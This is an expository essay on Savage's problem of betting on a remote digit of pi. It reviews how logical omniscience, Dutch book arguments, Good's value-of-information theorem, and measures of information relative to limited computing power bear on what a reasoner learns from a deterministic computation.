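# Treating computation as information for reasoners who are not logically omniscient

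## Savage's problem of the remote digit of pi

The theory of personal probability sets out how a person should make decisions under uncertainty. In this theory, a probability measures how confident one person is that something is true. Rival accounts treat probability as a long-run frequency or as a logical relation between statements. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti discovered the personal view independently between the two world wars, and the American statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage made it a foundation for statistics in a 1954 book. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage listed the problems in the theory that he could not solve to his own satisfaction.

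Suppose someone has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so anyone who knows the definition and can do arithmetic already has all the premises needed to derive it. Savage's postulates commit people to acting on the logical implications of everything they know, so the bettor ought to choose the right digit. A human being could comply only by computing it, which Savage wrote would be "wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize involved". The philosopher Ian Hacking opened a reply with this passage.

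Savage meant the theory to help people police their own decisions for inconsistency, not to describe how they think, so the fact that nobody knows the remote digits of pi is not by itself an objection to it. Savage was troubled that a bettor who declines to compute the digit seems to be doing the right thing. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that any such attempt would end in paradox. 園 (2001), *サヴェジ氏が指摘している個人的確率に関する幾つかの難点について*, a Japanese commentary on Savage's paper, described two ways this might happen. Weighing the cost of thinking about a decision takes more thought, whose cost must also be weighed, and so on without end. And an estimate of the cost of computing the digit, if it is to be as exact as the theory demands, may have to follow the computation step by step, so that the bettor would have the digit before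 learning that it was not worth computing. In practice a rough estimate would do, but Savage's theory does not allow rough estimates of matters that logic settles.

### Credence, learning and choice

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, states the usual link between credence and betting: someone with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow should be willing to pay any price below $7 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains and nothing otherwise.

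The probability axioms are three conditions on a person's credences:

- No credence is negative.
- A tautology has credence 1, as with "it will rain or it will not".
- If two statements cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. Someone who gives 1/6 to a die's landing on five and 1/6 to its landing on six should give 1/3 to "five or six".

Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning, a person who learns E changes their credence in any statement A to their old credence in A given E, which is c(A and E) divided by c(E). For example, someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number raises their credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

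The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible consequences, weighted by the person's credences. At a price of $6, the bet on rain gains $4 with credence 0.7 and loses $6 with credence 0.3, so its expected gain is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = $1, and a person who values money in proportion to its amount should buy it. Savage defined an act as an assignment of a consequence to each state of the world, and a state as a possible list of answers to every question that bears on the decision. This definition causes trouble for a bet on a digit of pi, because a list with the wrong digit does not describe a way the world could be, so there is no state in which a bettor who backs the right digit loses.

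### How a sure loss leads to logical omniscience

The best-known argument that a rational person's credences obey the axioms is the Dutch book argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to Ramsey. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for one side whatever happens. The encyclopedia's supplement on Bayesian epistemology gives the example of a person with credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. This person will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays out, so the person spends $1.02 to get $1 back. A theorem establishes that a Dutch book exists against any credences that break the axioms, and a converse theorem establishes that, given suitable limits on the bets, none exists against credences that obey them.

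Now suppose the remote digit of pi is 7, and the bettor, who has not computed it, gives each of the ten digits credence 1/10. These credences add up to 1, so the trick with the two bets does not work, but a single bet is enough to guarantee a loss. The bettor considers 10 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7. A bookmaker buys this bet from the bettor for 10 cents and collects $1. The bettor loses 90 cents in every possible world, because the digit is 7 in all of them. The same method works against any credence q below 1 in a logical truth, and the bettor loses 1 − q for each dollar of the stake.

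Consequences come under the same discipline as logical truths. If A implies B, then A and not-B cannot both be true, and the third axiom gives

c(A or not-B) = c(A) + c(not-B) = c(A) + 1 − c(B).

No credence exceeds 1, so c(A) is at most c(B). A person certain of the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi must therefore be certain of every digit of pi, whether or not arithmetic counts as part of logic. So Hacking took Savage's problem to be general, as much about logical consequence as about logical truth.

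Logical omniscience is the requirement that a reasoner have credence 1 in every logical truth and at least as much credence in a consequence as in whatever implies it.

The pi case differs from the rain case in what the bookmaker has to know. Anybody can see that 51 cents and 51 cents make more than a dollar, but in the pi case the bookmaker has to know that the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who knew no more than the bettor might just as well have sold the bet as bought it, and the bettor would then have gained 90 cents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kennedy and Chihara made an objection of this kind in 1979. The entry adds that if a "sure" loss means one that a person can foresee, an agent with credence in a necessary falsehood need not face one. The argument also favors the wrong bettor. Someone who adopts credence 1 that the digit is 7 on a whim escapes the loss by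 luck, while someone who spreads credence evenly over the ten digits, which is all the evidence supports, does not.

Pettigrew points out that the Dutch book argument, which compares how a person fares across a set of worlds, establishes logical omniscience as a requirement only if every world in the set is logically possible. A bettor who has not computed the digit has not yet ruled out a world in which it is 3. Hacking's solution, which Pettigrew extends, starts from this point. Everyday judgement also counts against requiring logical omniscience. Pettigrew describes a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and has to work out whether Peirce's Law, the formula (((p → q) → p) → p), is a tautology. It is, but there seems to be nothing irrational in the student's being unsure at the start, or in growing more confident as the formula comes out true in each of the table's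 four rows.

### Why an omniscient reasoner has no use for a computation

The value of information is the expected utility of deciding after learning something minus the expected utility of deciding now, judged by present credences. Suppose the bettor wins $100 for naming the digit and nothing for a wrong answer. With credence 1/10 in each digit, a guess is worth $10. A bettor who can first read the digit off a computer can expect to win the full $100, so reading it is worth $90.

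For a logically omniscient bettor the sum comes out differently. Such a bettor has credence 1 in the right digit before the computer starts, so naming a digit now is already worth $100, and naming it afterwards is worth $100 too. The computation is worth nothing. This has nothing to do with the size of the prize or with the question on which the bettor is betting. Let E be the statement that a certain program, on a certain input, returns a certain output. If the program is deterministic and E is true, E is a consequence of the program and the input, and an omniscient reasoner who knows both has c(E) = 1. Conditionalising on E then gives

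c(A given E) = c(A and E) / c(E) = c(A)

for every statement A whatever. No credence moves, so no act changes its expected utility, and the act that was best before the computation is best after it. If the computation costs anything at all, its net value is negative. (An omniscient reasoner might still learn something from a machine that could be faulty, but this would be news about the machine.)

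Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give an example of how badly this fits ordinary decisions. Professor Moriarty has set John Watson a logic problem and will explode a bomb unless Watson gives the right answer by noon. Experienced logicians take hours over the problem, Watson has never thought about it, and noon is seconds away. Watson then hears that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note takes a tiny bit of effort and is obviously permissible. But standard decision theory represents Watson as certain of the answer from the start, so it implies that he gains nothing by looking and that maximising expected utility requires him not to make the effort, even though looking would save his life.

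The theory must therefore allow that thinking can bring some benefit before it can address Savage's worry about the cost of thinking. If a computation has zero value, subtracting a cost only makes its net value negative.

Elga and Rayo argue that a theory of rational decision would allow too much if it dropped the requirement of omniscience and let people have any credences in logic and arithmetic. Someone who understands "and" but is more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny has made a mistake, and the theory ought to count it as one. A natural compromise is to require people to respect only the obvious implications, but this doesn't work for a single set of credences. Suppose A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. A person whose credences c respect every step has c(A₁) ≤ c(A₂) ≤ … ≤ c(Aₙ), and so c(A₁) ≤ c(Aₙ), however far from obvious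 it is that A₁ implies Aₙ. Working out a digit of pi by hand is such a chain, made up of small sums that a schoolchild could check. A theory that lets a rational person not know the digit must therefore give up more than the hard implications. Elga and Rayo give up the single set of credences and let a person have several, each in force under different conditions.

### Too costly, not known, not possible

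The remote digit is an easy case in one way, because a method for finding it exists and people know it. Hacking distinguished three situations that a phrase like "the cost of thinking" conflates.

The algorithm for computing a remote digit of pi is known, and the only obstacle is the work of running it. Savage's paper gives a similar, more everyday example. A person composing a ten-word telegram has a finite list of possible messages to choose from, most of them plainly useless, but still cannot be confident of having found the best one. Even after the person's best efforts, a friend may suggest a clear improvement.

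For some other mathematical questions, nobody knows a method that is sure to produce an answer. When Savage wrote in 1967, one such question was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A machine could search for a counterexample, but if there was none the search would never end. A person betting on the theorem knew of no fixed amount of computation that would guarantee an answer. The theory of personal probability nevertheless required credence 1 in the theorem if the accepted axioms implied it.

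For some classes of questions, no algorithm can answer every question in the class. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure correctly sorts every sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") into logical truths and the rest. For any one sentence, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gives the right answer, and the difficulty is knowing which. But a person who wanted to give credence 1 to all the logical truths and to nothing else in the class could not do it by following any rule, however much time and money they had.

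Free computation, which uses no time, money or memory and changes only the reasoner's credences, removes the obstacle only where an algorithm is known. It would let Savage's bettor find the digit of pi. But it would not have guaranteed anyone in 1967 an answer on Fermat's Last Theorem, and it cannot provide a general test for logical truth. So a reasoner with unlimited free computation may still be uncertain about logic, and has to decide which computations to run without knowing what they will return, or whether they will return anything.

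Even if the computation is free, we can ask what the bettor learns from it, given that the digit already followed from what the bettor knew, and whether learning the digit can be expected to hurt. For ordinary evidence, a theorem that I. J. Good published in the same year as Savage's paper shows that free information never lowers expected utility. The $90 in the example above, which looks like an instance of this theorem, assumes that the bettor treats the ten digits as a partition, a set of answers of which exactly one is true, and will conditionalise on the output. Logical omniscience would ensure that the bettor treats the digits this way, but it would also make the computation worth nothing to the bettor.

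## What is learned when a deterministic computation finishes

Suppose someone runs a program that computes the millionth digit of pi, counting the initial 3 as the first. The program prints 5. The person had no idea of the answer beforehand and would now bet on it, so they seem to have learned something, but under standard information theory they gained zero information.

Claude Shannon, who founded that theory in 1948, measured the information in an outcome by its improbability. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, and the entropy of a random quantity is the average of this figure over its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a digit picked with equal probability from ten has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. When a deterministic program f receives a random input X, each particular input x has only one possible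 output, f(x), which has probability 1 given x and so carries log₂(1/1) = 0 bits. The entropy of the output given the input, H(f(X) | X), is therefore 0. The pi program has no random input, so the entropy of its output is also 0. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that in Shannon's theory an object that is not random contains no information.

Andrey Kolmogorov's later measure, the length of the shortest program that prints an object, gives much the same result. A short program prints the first million digits of pi, so those digits contain hardly any information. Neither measure accounts for how long a program runs. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned chess only by playing against itself. The trained system takes up megabytes and plays better than any human, but both measures imply that it learned almost nothing,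 because the rules of chess and the learning algorithm are simple to describe.

Philosophers ran into the same difficulty with logic. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) describes the usual account, on which the information in a statement is the set of possible worlds it rules out. A mathematical truth rules out none. Carl Hempel accepted in 1945 that a theorem adds nothing to its axioms, though it may be psychologically new to the person who proves it. The logician Jaakko Hintikka thought that logic and mathematics would then have no point, and he called the problem a "scandal of deduction". Hempel's concession also doesn't explain why the psychological novelty was worth $90 to Savage's bettor.

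If we use the bettor's own credence of 1/10 instead of the probability 1, the printed digit carries 3.32 bits. But it is unclear what the ten credences of 1/10 are credences in. Good's theorem on free information requires a partition whose alternatives settle the bet, including one in which a person who backs 3 wins. An account of what the bettor learns from the computation can fail to meet this requirement by leaving the bettor with only one alternative or by supplying alternatives that have no bearing on the prize.

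### Possibilities that are only apparent

Hintikka's own solution was to distinguish surface information from depth information. Some of the possibilities that a statement seems to leave open are contradictory, but it takes logical work to find this out. Hintikka (2005), in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, explains that surface information counts these possibilities and depth information leaves them out. Logically equivalent statements always have the same depth information but may differ in surface information.

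Hintikka developed the idea for first-order logic, where a sentence amounts to a list of alternative descriptions of the world, each relating only a limited number of individuals. A description may look consistent until someone expands it to include more individuals. If the expansion exposes a contradiction, the reasoner strikes out the description, and the original sentence turns out to exclude more than it seemed to. Deduction therefore raises surface information but leaves depth information unchanged. Depth information cannot be calculated in general, because no algorithm finds every contradictory description, and Hintikka thought it nearly absurd to measure information by something people cannot calculate.

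Before the program computing the digit of pi finishes, "the digit is 3" is one of ten apparent possibilities, and the run eliminates nine of them. A bettor needs credences, which are weights on possibilities, but Hintikka wrote that merely apparent possibilities do not seem "capable of being weighted in an interesting way". He proposed to measure surface information by the difficulty of eliminating them instead. From that measure the bettor could learn how much work it takes to find the digit, but not how much to pay for a bet on 3.

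D'Agostino and Floridi raise a further problem. In propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", surface and depth information coincide, so no deduction in it is informative. By this measure, the student who works out that Peirce's Law is a tautology gains no information. The problem also affects computing a digit of pi, because any computation of a known length can be rewritten as a very long propositional formula. The same digit could then be informative in one notation but not in another.

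D'Agostino and Floridi offer a different test, based on what they call virtual information. To infer r from "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r", a reasoner supposes first that p is true and then that q is true, though the premises contain neither supposition. D'Agostino and Floridi count a propositional inference as informative if every proof of it needs suppositions like these, and they grade inferences by how deeply the suppositions have to be nested. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) extend the approach to first-order logic. The test suits puzzles in which a person has to guess and backtrack. A deterministic program needs no suppositions, because each state of the machine fixes the next, so by this test an ordinary run is uninformative however long it takes.

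### Facts about sentences

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker used only possible worlds and looked for the missing information in language. He took a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, so there is only one necessary truth, the set of all of them. "2 + 2 = 4" and "the millionth digit of pi is 5" both express it, so anyone who knows one knows the other. According to Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, Stalnaker explains apparent ignorance of mathematics as ignorance of what sentences express. A person who seems not to know that 5,801 is prime does not know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses the necessary truth. It is a contingent fact that the sentence does so, because people could have used the same words to mean something else.

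The account gives Savage's bettor ten alternatives, one for each digit. In some worlds the sentence "the millionth digit of pi is 3" expresses a truth, in others the sentence with 4 does, and so on. If the bettor considers only worlds in which exactly one of the ten sentences is true, these alternatives form a partition, and the bettor's credences can obey the ordinary axioms. Whichever alternative holds also settles the bet, if the bookmaker pays whoever backed the true sentence.

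Treating a fact about pi as a fact about English is odd. If an English speaker and a French speaker each run the program, they learn about different sentences, although they seem to have learned the same thing. The logician Alonzo Church raised a translation problem for accounts of this kind. *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information* (Nuffer 2009) argues that a variant of it applies to Stalnaker's account and that his attempt to avoid it fails. This may not matter much for a decision, since a bettor only needs to be unsure which sentence is true.

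A more serious objection, which Stalnaker himself raised, is that the bettor cannot stay unsure. Soysal sets it out for an imaginary mathematician called Ola, and it carries over to pi:

- The bettor is certain that the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi are true sentences.
- The bettor is certain that the rules of calculation lead from true sentences only to true sentences.
- The rules lead from those axioms and that definition to "the millionth digit of pi is 5". This is a fact about strings of symbols, and it holds in every possible world.

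The sentence with 5 in it is therefore true in every world to which the bettor gives any credence. This rules out the other nine alternatives, so running the program has no value. A bettor could keep those alternatives open only by doubting the axioms or the rules, but someone who understands arithmetic and has not done the sum doubts neither.

### Information that a person cannot use

Stalnaker replied that a person can have information for one purpose and lack it for another, an idea Elga and Rayo developed into a decision theory. In their example, two people try to complete an English word from four blanks followed by M and T. Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, and both would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT, but only one of them thinks of it when looking at the blanks.

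Elga and Rayo represent such a person by a table. Each row lists the person's credences in one type of situation, such as "working on the puzzle with 'dreamt' in mind", and the person maximises expected utility using the credences for their current situation. The credences in every row satisfy the probability axioms over possible worlds. In some of these worlds "and", "or" and "not" do not have their usual meanings, so the credences in a row need not be 1 for every logical truth. When a person attends to some sentences, the obvious logical relations between them become available, and the credences in every row are conditional on this information.

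In one of their examples Moriarty offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson at first gives it a fair chance of being true. He then attends to "S" and "¬W", and learns that "S & ¬W" is true exactly when both are. Next he attends to "S & ¬W" together with "S", and learns that the first bracket is true exactly when S is. He works through the rest in the same way. By the end he has ruled out every world in which the sentence is true, and he declines the bet.

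This comes close to what the theorem on free information requires. Watson has coherent credences over alternatives that settle the bet, and he learns by conditionalisation. The formal model covers only "and", "or" and "not", but a similar one for arithmetic would let a bettor start with a credence of 1/10 in each digit and rule out nine of them, one small sum at a time.

The model still requires more competence than people have. Suppose someone is about to be dealt a card and is thinking only of the sentences "it is an ace" and "it is a heart". They might give these credences of 4/52 and 13/52, and give 1/52 to the ace of hearts. The model then requires a credence of exactly 16/52 in "it is an ace or a heart", even before they have had time to do the arithmetic. Elga and Rayo, who credit the example to Sinan Dogramaci, accept that a realistic theory would require less.

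Soysal objects that ignorance of mathematics is often nothing like the crossword case. Ola may have written all the axioms and rules on one sheet of paper, be using them together on a single task, and have forgotten none of them, yet still not know whether the theorem follows. The bettor is in the same position with the definition of pi. Elga and Rayo can reply that the bettor lacks information about how particular sentences are connected, and that this information becomes available only when the bettor attends to those sentences. But then no row can include certainty that the rules of calculation always preserve truth, because that general belief alone would determine the digit. Most people who can do arithmetic would say they are certain of it.

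Soysal proposes adding a computational condition to knowledge. To know that a mathematical sentence is true, a person must have information that implies it and an algorithm that reliably answers "True" when given the sentence, within some limit on time, attention or energy. The bettor had the information all along. When the program finishes, the bettor also gains an algorithm that takes very little effort, which is to remember the answer. Whether the bettor knew the digit before the run depends on the limit, since a person with a fast computer can find the answer in seconds. This is a plausible description of what changes, but it concerns what a person can do and cannot represent a credence of 1/10.

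### What the machine printed

A plainer answer is that the person has learned the physical fact that this machine printed a 5 on this occasion. The machine could have overheated, or its program could have had a bug, so a person can be unsure what it will print without being unsure of any mathematics. Hacking used soap films to illustrate how an experiment can settle a mathematical question. If someone dips a wire frame into soapy water, a film forms across it, and surface tension pulls the film towards the smallest area it can reach. A person who wants to know which surface with that edge has the least area can look at the film instead of solving the equations. The film may settle into a shape that is smaller only than its near neighbors, so it provides imperfect evidence, as a computer does.

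The ten digits, plus "anything else" in case the machine crashes, make a good partition of the possible outputs. The problem is that the prize depends on the digit of pi, which is 5 in every possible world. In any possible world where the machine prints 3, it has malfunctioned, and a bettor who trusts it loses. The bettor, however, reasons that if the machine prints 3, the digit is probably 3. Credences over possible worlds cannot represent this reasoning, because the digit is not 3 in any possible world.

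The bookmaker could agree to pay according to what the machine prints. But if the bettor knows the program and thinks there is one chance in a million of a malfunction, the axioms require a credence of at least 0.999999 that the machine will print 5. The ten possible outputs can have roughly equal credences only if the bettor knows very little about the machine or the program, and Savage's bettor knows more than that.

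### Information relative to computing power

Computer scientists have changed the measure of information to account for limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the example of an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. By Shannon's measure, the message reveals as much about the plans as the plain text does, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it reveals nothing to a reader who cannot break the code.

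They define information relative to a set V of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. A rule f takes an observation x, or a blank ∅, and returns a probability for each possible value y of the quantity Y that the observer wants to predict. The observer must always be free to ignore x: if some rule in V ever returns a certain set of probabilities, V must also contain a rule that returns those probabilities whatever the observation. The definitions are then:

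H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any rule in V achieves

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any rule in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

I_V is the information X carries about Y that a reasoner can use when limited to the rules in V. If V contains every possible rule, I_V equals Shannon mutual information. If X is an encrypted message and V contains only ways of reading ordinary text, decrypting X increases I_V.

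If Y is always the millionth digit of pi, the rule "answer 5" is as short and fast as the rule "answer 3". H_V(Y) is defined by the best rule in V, so it is zero, and the program again adds nothing. The result is different if Y is the digit at a position N picked at random from the first billion. Suppose V contains only rules that are too quick to compute pi and too short to store its digits, and that none of them beats guessing. Then H_V(Y) and H_V(Y | N) are both about 3.32 bits, so N carries no usable information about Y, although by Shannon's measure it carries all 3.32 bits. Once the program has run, the rule "copy the output" predicts Y perfectly, so the output carries 3.32 usable bits.

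Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information by computation. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to datasets, describes processing as making existing information more usable without creating any. The two descriptions give the same value for every measurement and differ only on whether "information" should keep Shannon's meaning.

I_V is an average and is never negative, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the corresponding score for a single case can be negative. Suppose a rule gives the true digit a probability of 1/10 before seeing the position, and a misleading pattern then lowers this to 1/20. The score for that position is log₂(1/20) − log₂(1/10) = −1 bit.

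Finzi and colleagues go further and separate what an observer can learn from what looks like noise to that observer. For a time limit T and random data X, they look for the program P that makes the following sum as small as possible, among programs that run within the limit:

|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X))

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can find. The other term, for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, and it measures what remains unpredictable.

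If the time limit is long enough to compute the first million binary digits of pi, the best program is a short one that computes them, and their time-bounded entropy is zero. If the limit is too short and no faster program finds a pattern, an observer can do no better than treat the digits as coin tosses. The time-bounded entropy is then about a million bits, and there is hardly any epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe that such programs exist but have not proved it. When a generator stretches k bits into n, the Shannon entropy stays at k, but the time-bounded entropy rises to nearly n.

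Another experiment measured time-bounded entropy and epiplexity for cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Language models had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from its starting state. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly, and both quantities were small. Under rule 30, the models never improved, so time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity was zero. Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, and both quantities were substantial. The three programs are almost the same length and take the same number of steps, so how much an observer can learn from an output depends on more than the amount of computation that produced it.

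Both measures show that a deterministic computation can add information for an observer with limited computing power. But the alternatives and their probabilities come from a random draw, for example of the position N. Savage's bettor knows the position, so to use these probabilities as credences, the bettor would have to treat the millionth digit as if someone had picked it at random.

### An unknown parameter in place of the constant

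Good proposed a substitution of this kind, using an imaginary assistant he called the Statistician's Stooge. The Stooge knows which mathematical constant is in question but presents it to the statistician as a parameter θ of unknown value, so the statistician can be uncertain about θ in the ordinary way. Gaussian-process models of numerical methods similarly treat the function in a calculation as a random draw.

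In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane examined the device using a Monte Carlo estimate of 2/π, which is an estimate from repeated random trials. The classic method is to throw a needle repeatedly onto a floor ruled with parallel lines one needle-length apart. The needle crosses a line with probability 2/π, or about 0.637. Suppose the Stooge tells the statistician only that the needle crosses a line with some unknown probability θ, and the statistician spreads their initial credence evenly from 0 to 1. Their credence that θ lies between 0.6 and 0.7 starts at 0.1 and rises to about 0.7 if the needle crosses a line in 64 of 100 throws.

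Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane object that the statistician's question was about 2/π, while these credences are about θ. A statistician who knows that θ is 2/π has information that settles its value, and coherent credences must take that into account. The device works only if the statistician is denied this information, which means excluding other useful knowledge too. Anyone who remembers that π lies between 3.1 and 3.2 can work out that 2/π lies between 0.625 and 0.645, which is more precise than an estimate from 100 throws.

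Their own view is that a person who is uncertain about 2/π or a digit of pi has incoherent credences, but that incoherence comes in degrees. They measure it by the sure loss a bookmaker can impose, relative to the size of the bets. Savage's bettor, who faced a sure loss of 90 cents on the dollar, would lose only 40 cents after raising the credence in the true digit to 0.6. Similarly, a statistician who applies the needle credences directly to 2/π cuts the loss on "between 0.6 and 0.7" from 90 cents to about 30. A person can therefore learn from a computation, even an unfinished one, by becoming less incoherent.

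Calling the bettor incoherent is accurate, but it does not provide the alternatives that Good's theorem needs. "The digit is 3" and "0 = 1" are both true in no possible world, yet the bettor gives the first a credence of 1/10 and the second a credence of 0. An expected utility that averages over possible worlds cannot use both numbers. The bettor also cannot calculate the degree of incoherence in advance, because that requires knowing the digit.

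Only Elga and Rayo's account gives the bettor both a partition that settles the bet and a rule for learning which member of the partition is true. It does this by using worlds in which words have different meanings. A seventh answer is that the computation rules out impossible worlds. On this view, words keep their usual meanings, and the bettor can give credence to a world in which the millionth digit of pi really is 3.

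## When free information cannot be expected to hurt

Suppose a bettor gives some credence to each of the ten possible digits and can either bet now or run the program first. If running the program is free and counts as ordinary evidence, Good's theorem implies that the bettor can expect, before running it, to do at least as well by waiting, though a true clue may still mislead someone on a particular occasion.

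Good had several forerunners. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Savage proved a form of the theorem in his 1954 book, and that Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Torsell (2024) adds a 1931 paper by Hosiasson in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

### The proof

Let u(a, s) be the utility of act a in state s, EU(a) the expected utility of a under present credences, and EU(a given E) the expected utility of a under credences conditional on E. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the possible answers, each with positive credence. Let a* be the best act now and bₖ the best act after learning Eₖ.

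1. EU(a*) = Σₛ c(s) u(a*, s), by definition.
2. c(s) = Σₖ c(Eₖ) c(s given Eₖ) for every state s, because exactly one answer is true.
3. Putting line 2 into line 1 gives EU(a*) = Σₖ c(Eₖ) EU(a* given Eₖ).
4. EU(a* given Eₖ) ≤ EU(bₖ given Eₖ) for every k, because bₖ is the best act after learning Eₖ.
5. Therefore EU(a*) ≤ Σₖ c(Eₖ) EU(bₖ given Eₖ).

The right-hand side of line 5 is the present expected utility of learning the answer and then choosing. The value of information is this sum minus EU(a*), so it is never negative. It is positive unless some act is among the best for every possible answer.

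In the earlier example of a $100 prize for naming the digit, naming 7 now is worth $10. Suppose a free program reports only whether the digit is even or odd. By line 3, the $10 is the average of $20 if the report is "odd" and $0 if it is "even". But after "even" the bettor can switch to 4, which is then worth $20. Waiting is therefore worth $20 in either case, so the report is worth $10. If the bettor could take a sure $60 instead of naming a digit, they would take it whatever the report, and the report would be worth nothing.

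### What the proof assumes

Skyrms draws attention to several assumptions that are easy to overlook, and illustrates some of them with stories. The proof needs these four:

- The answers form a partition. Line 2 depends on this, and it can fail when answers overlap.
- The person will conditionalise on the answer, and is certain of this now. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm in the prisoner's brain. The worm will make the prisoner conditionalise on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows.
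- The person maximises expected utility both now and later. A compulsive loser, who conditionalises correctly and then picks the worst act, has no reason to want information.
- Learning changes neither the available acts nor the states. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and makes sure that it is dry by lighting it.

The theorem also depends on Savage's way of calculating expected utility, in which a person's credences in the states do not vary with the act. In Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, the value of an act is the utility a person would expect on learning that they had chosen it. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show that the theorem fails in Jeffrey's theory. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the chooser would also take $1,000 lying in plain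 view. Under Jeffrey's theory, the chooser should take only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million. If the chooser may look inside first, they will prefer to take the extra $1,000 whatever they see, and people who take it usually find the closed box empty. Under Jeffrey's theory, the chooser should therefore refuse a free look.

A bet on a digit of pi raises no such trouble, since nobody's choice of bet is evidence about pi. A free computation also does not change the digit or the available bets. For a reasoner who is not logically omniscient, the doubtful assumptions are that the answers form a partition and that the reasoner will conditionalise on the true one. A condition stated only in terms of present and future credences would help, because we could apply it without first deciding what the reasoner learns from a computation.

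### The martingale property

The obvious candidate is the martingale property, which holds for a statement A when a reasoner's current credence in A equals the current expectation of their later credence in A. The name comes from the mathematics of gambling, where a martingale is a sequence of quantities, such as a gambler's successive fortunes in a fair game, with no expected gain or loss at any step.

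Conditionalising on a partition guarantees the property. If the answer is Eₖ, the later credence in A will be c(A given Eₖ), so its present expectation is

Σₖ c(Eₖ) c(A given Eₖ) = Σₖ c(A and Eₖ) = c(A).

In the even-or-odd example, the bettor's credence that the digit is 7 will go from 1/10 to either 1/5 or 0, with equal probability, and the average is still 1/10.

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves a result in the other direction. He considers a person whose credences change although no statement the person can express captures what they learned, and asks when the change could have come from conditionalising on some partition in a richer set of possibilities. Extending a theorem of Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, he shows that this is possible exactly when the present credences are a weighted average of the possible later ones, for some non-negative weights that add up to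 1. A person with the martingale property for every statement meets this condition, with their present credences about the outcome as the weights.

A faulty procedure can have the martingale property and still do harm, so the theorem needs more than that property. Suppose a reasoner has credence 1/2 in A, and the procedure will leave them with credence 0.9 if A is false and 0.1 if A is true. The expected later credence is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 1/2, so the martingale property holds for A. Now offer the reasoner a $1 bet at even odds, on either side. Before the procedure, both sides have an expected gain of zero. Afterwards, the reasoner expects to gain 80 cents by betting on A if their credence is 0.9, or against A if it is 0.1. In both cases they bet on the wrong side and lose $1. Judged by the reasoner's credences before the procedure, its value is therefore −$1.

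A reliable test could produce the same two later credences with the same probabilities. The table gives the reasoner's present credence in each combination of later credence and truth.

| Later credence in A | Reliable test, A true | Reliable test, A false | Faulty procedure, A true | Faulty procedure, A false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |

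With the reliable test, the later reasoner bets on the winning side nine times in ten, so the test is worth 80 cents. The martingale property does not distinguish the two cases, because it depends only on how probable each later credence is, not on whether credence tends to be higher when the proposition is true. Both later credences have probability 1/2 in both cases.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the same kind with credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and calls the source of such opinions an "anti-expert". Huttegger notes that changing one's credences to match an anti-expert's passes his own test, and concludes that passing is at best necessary for rational learning.

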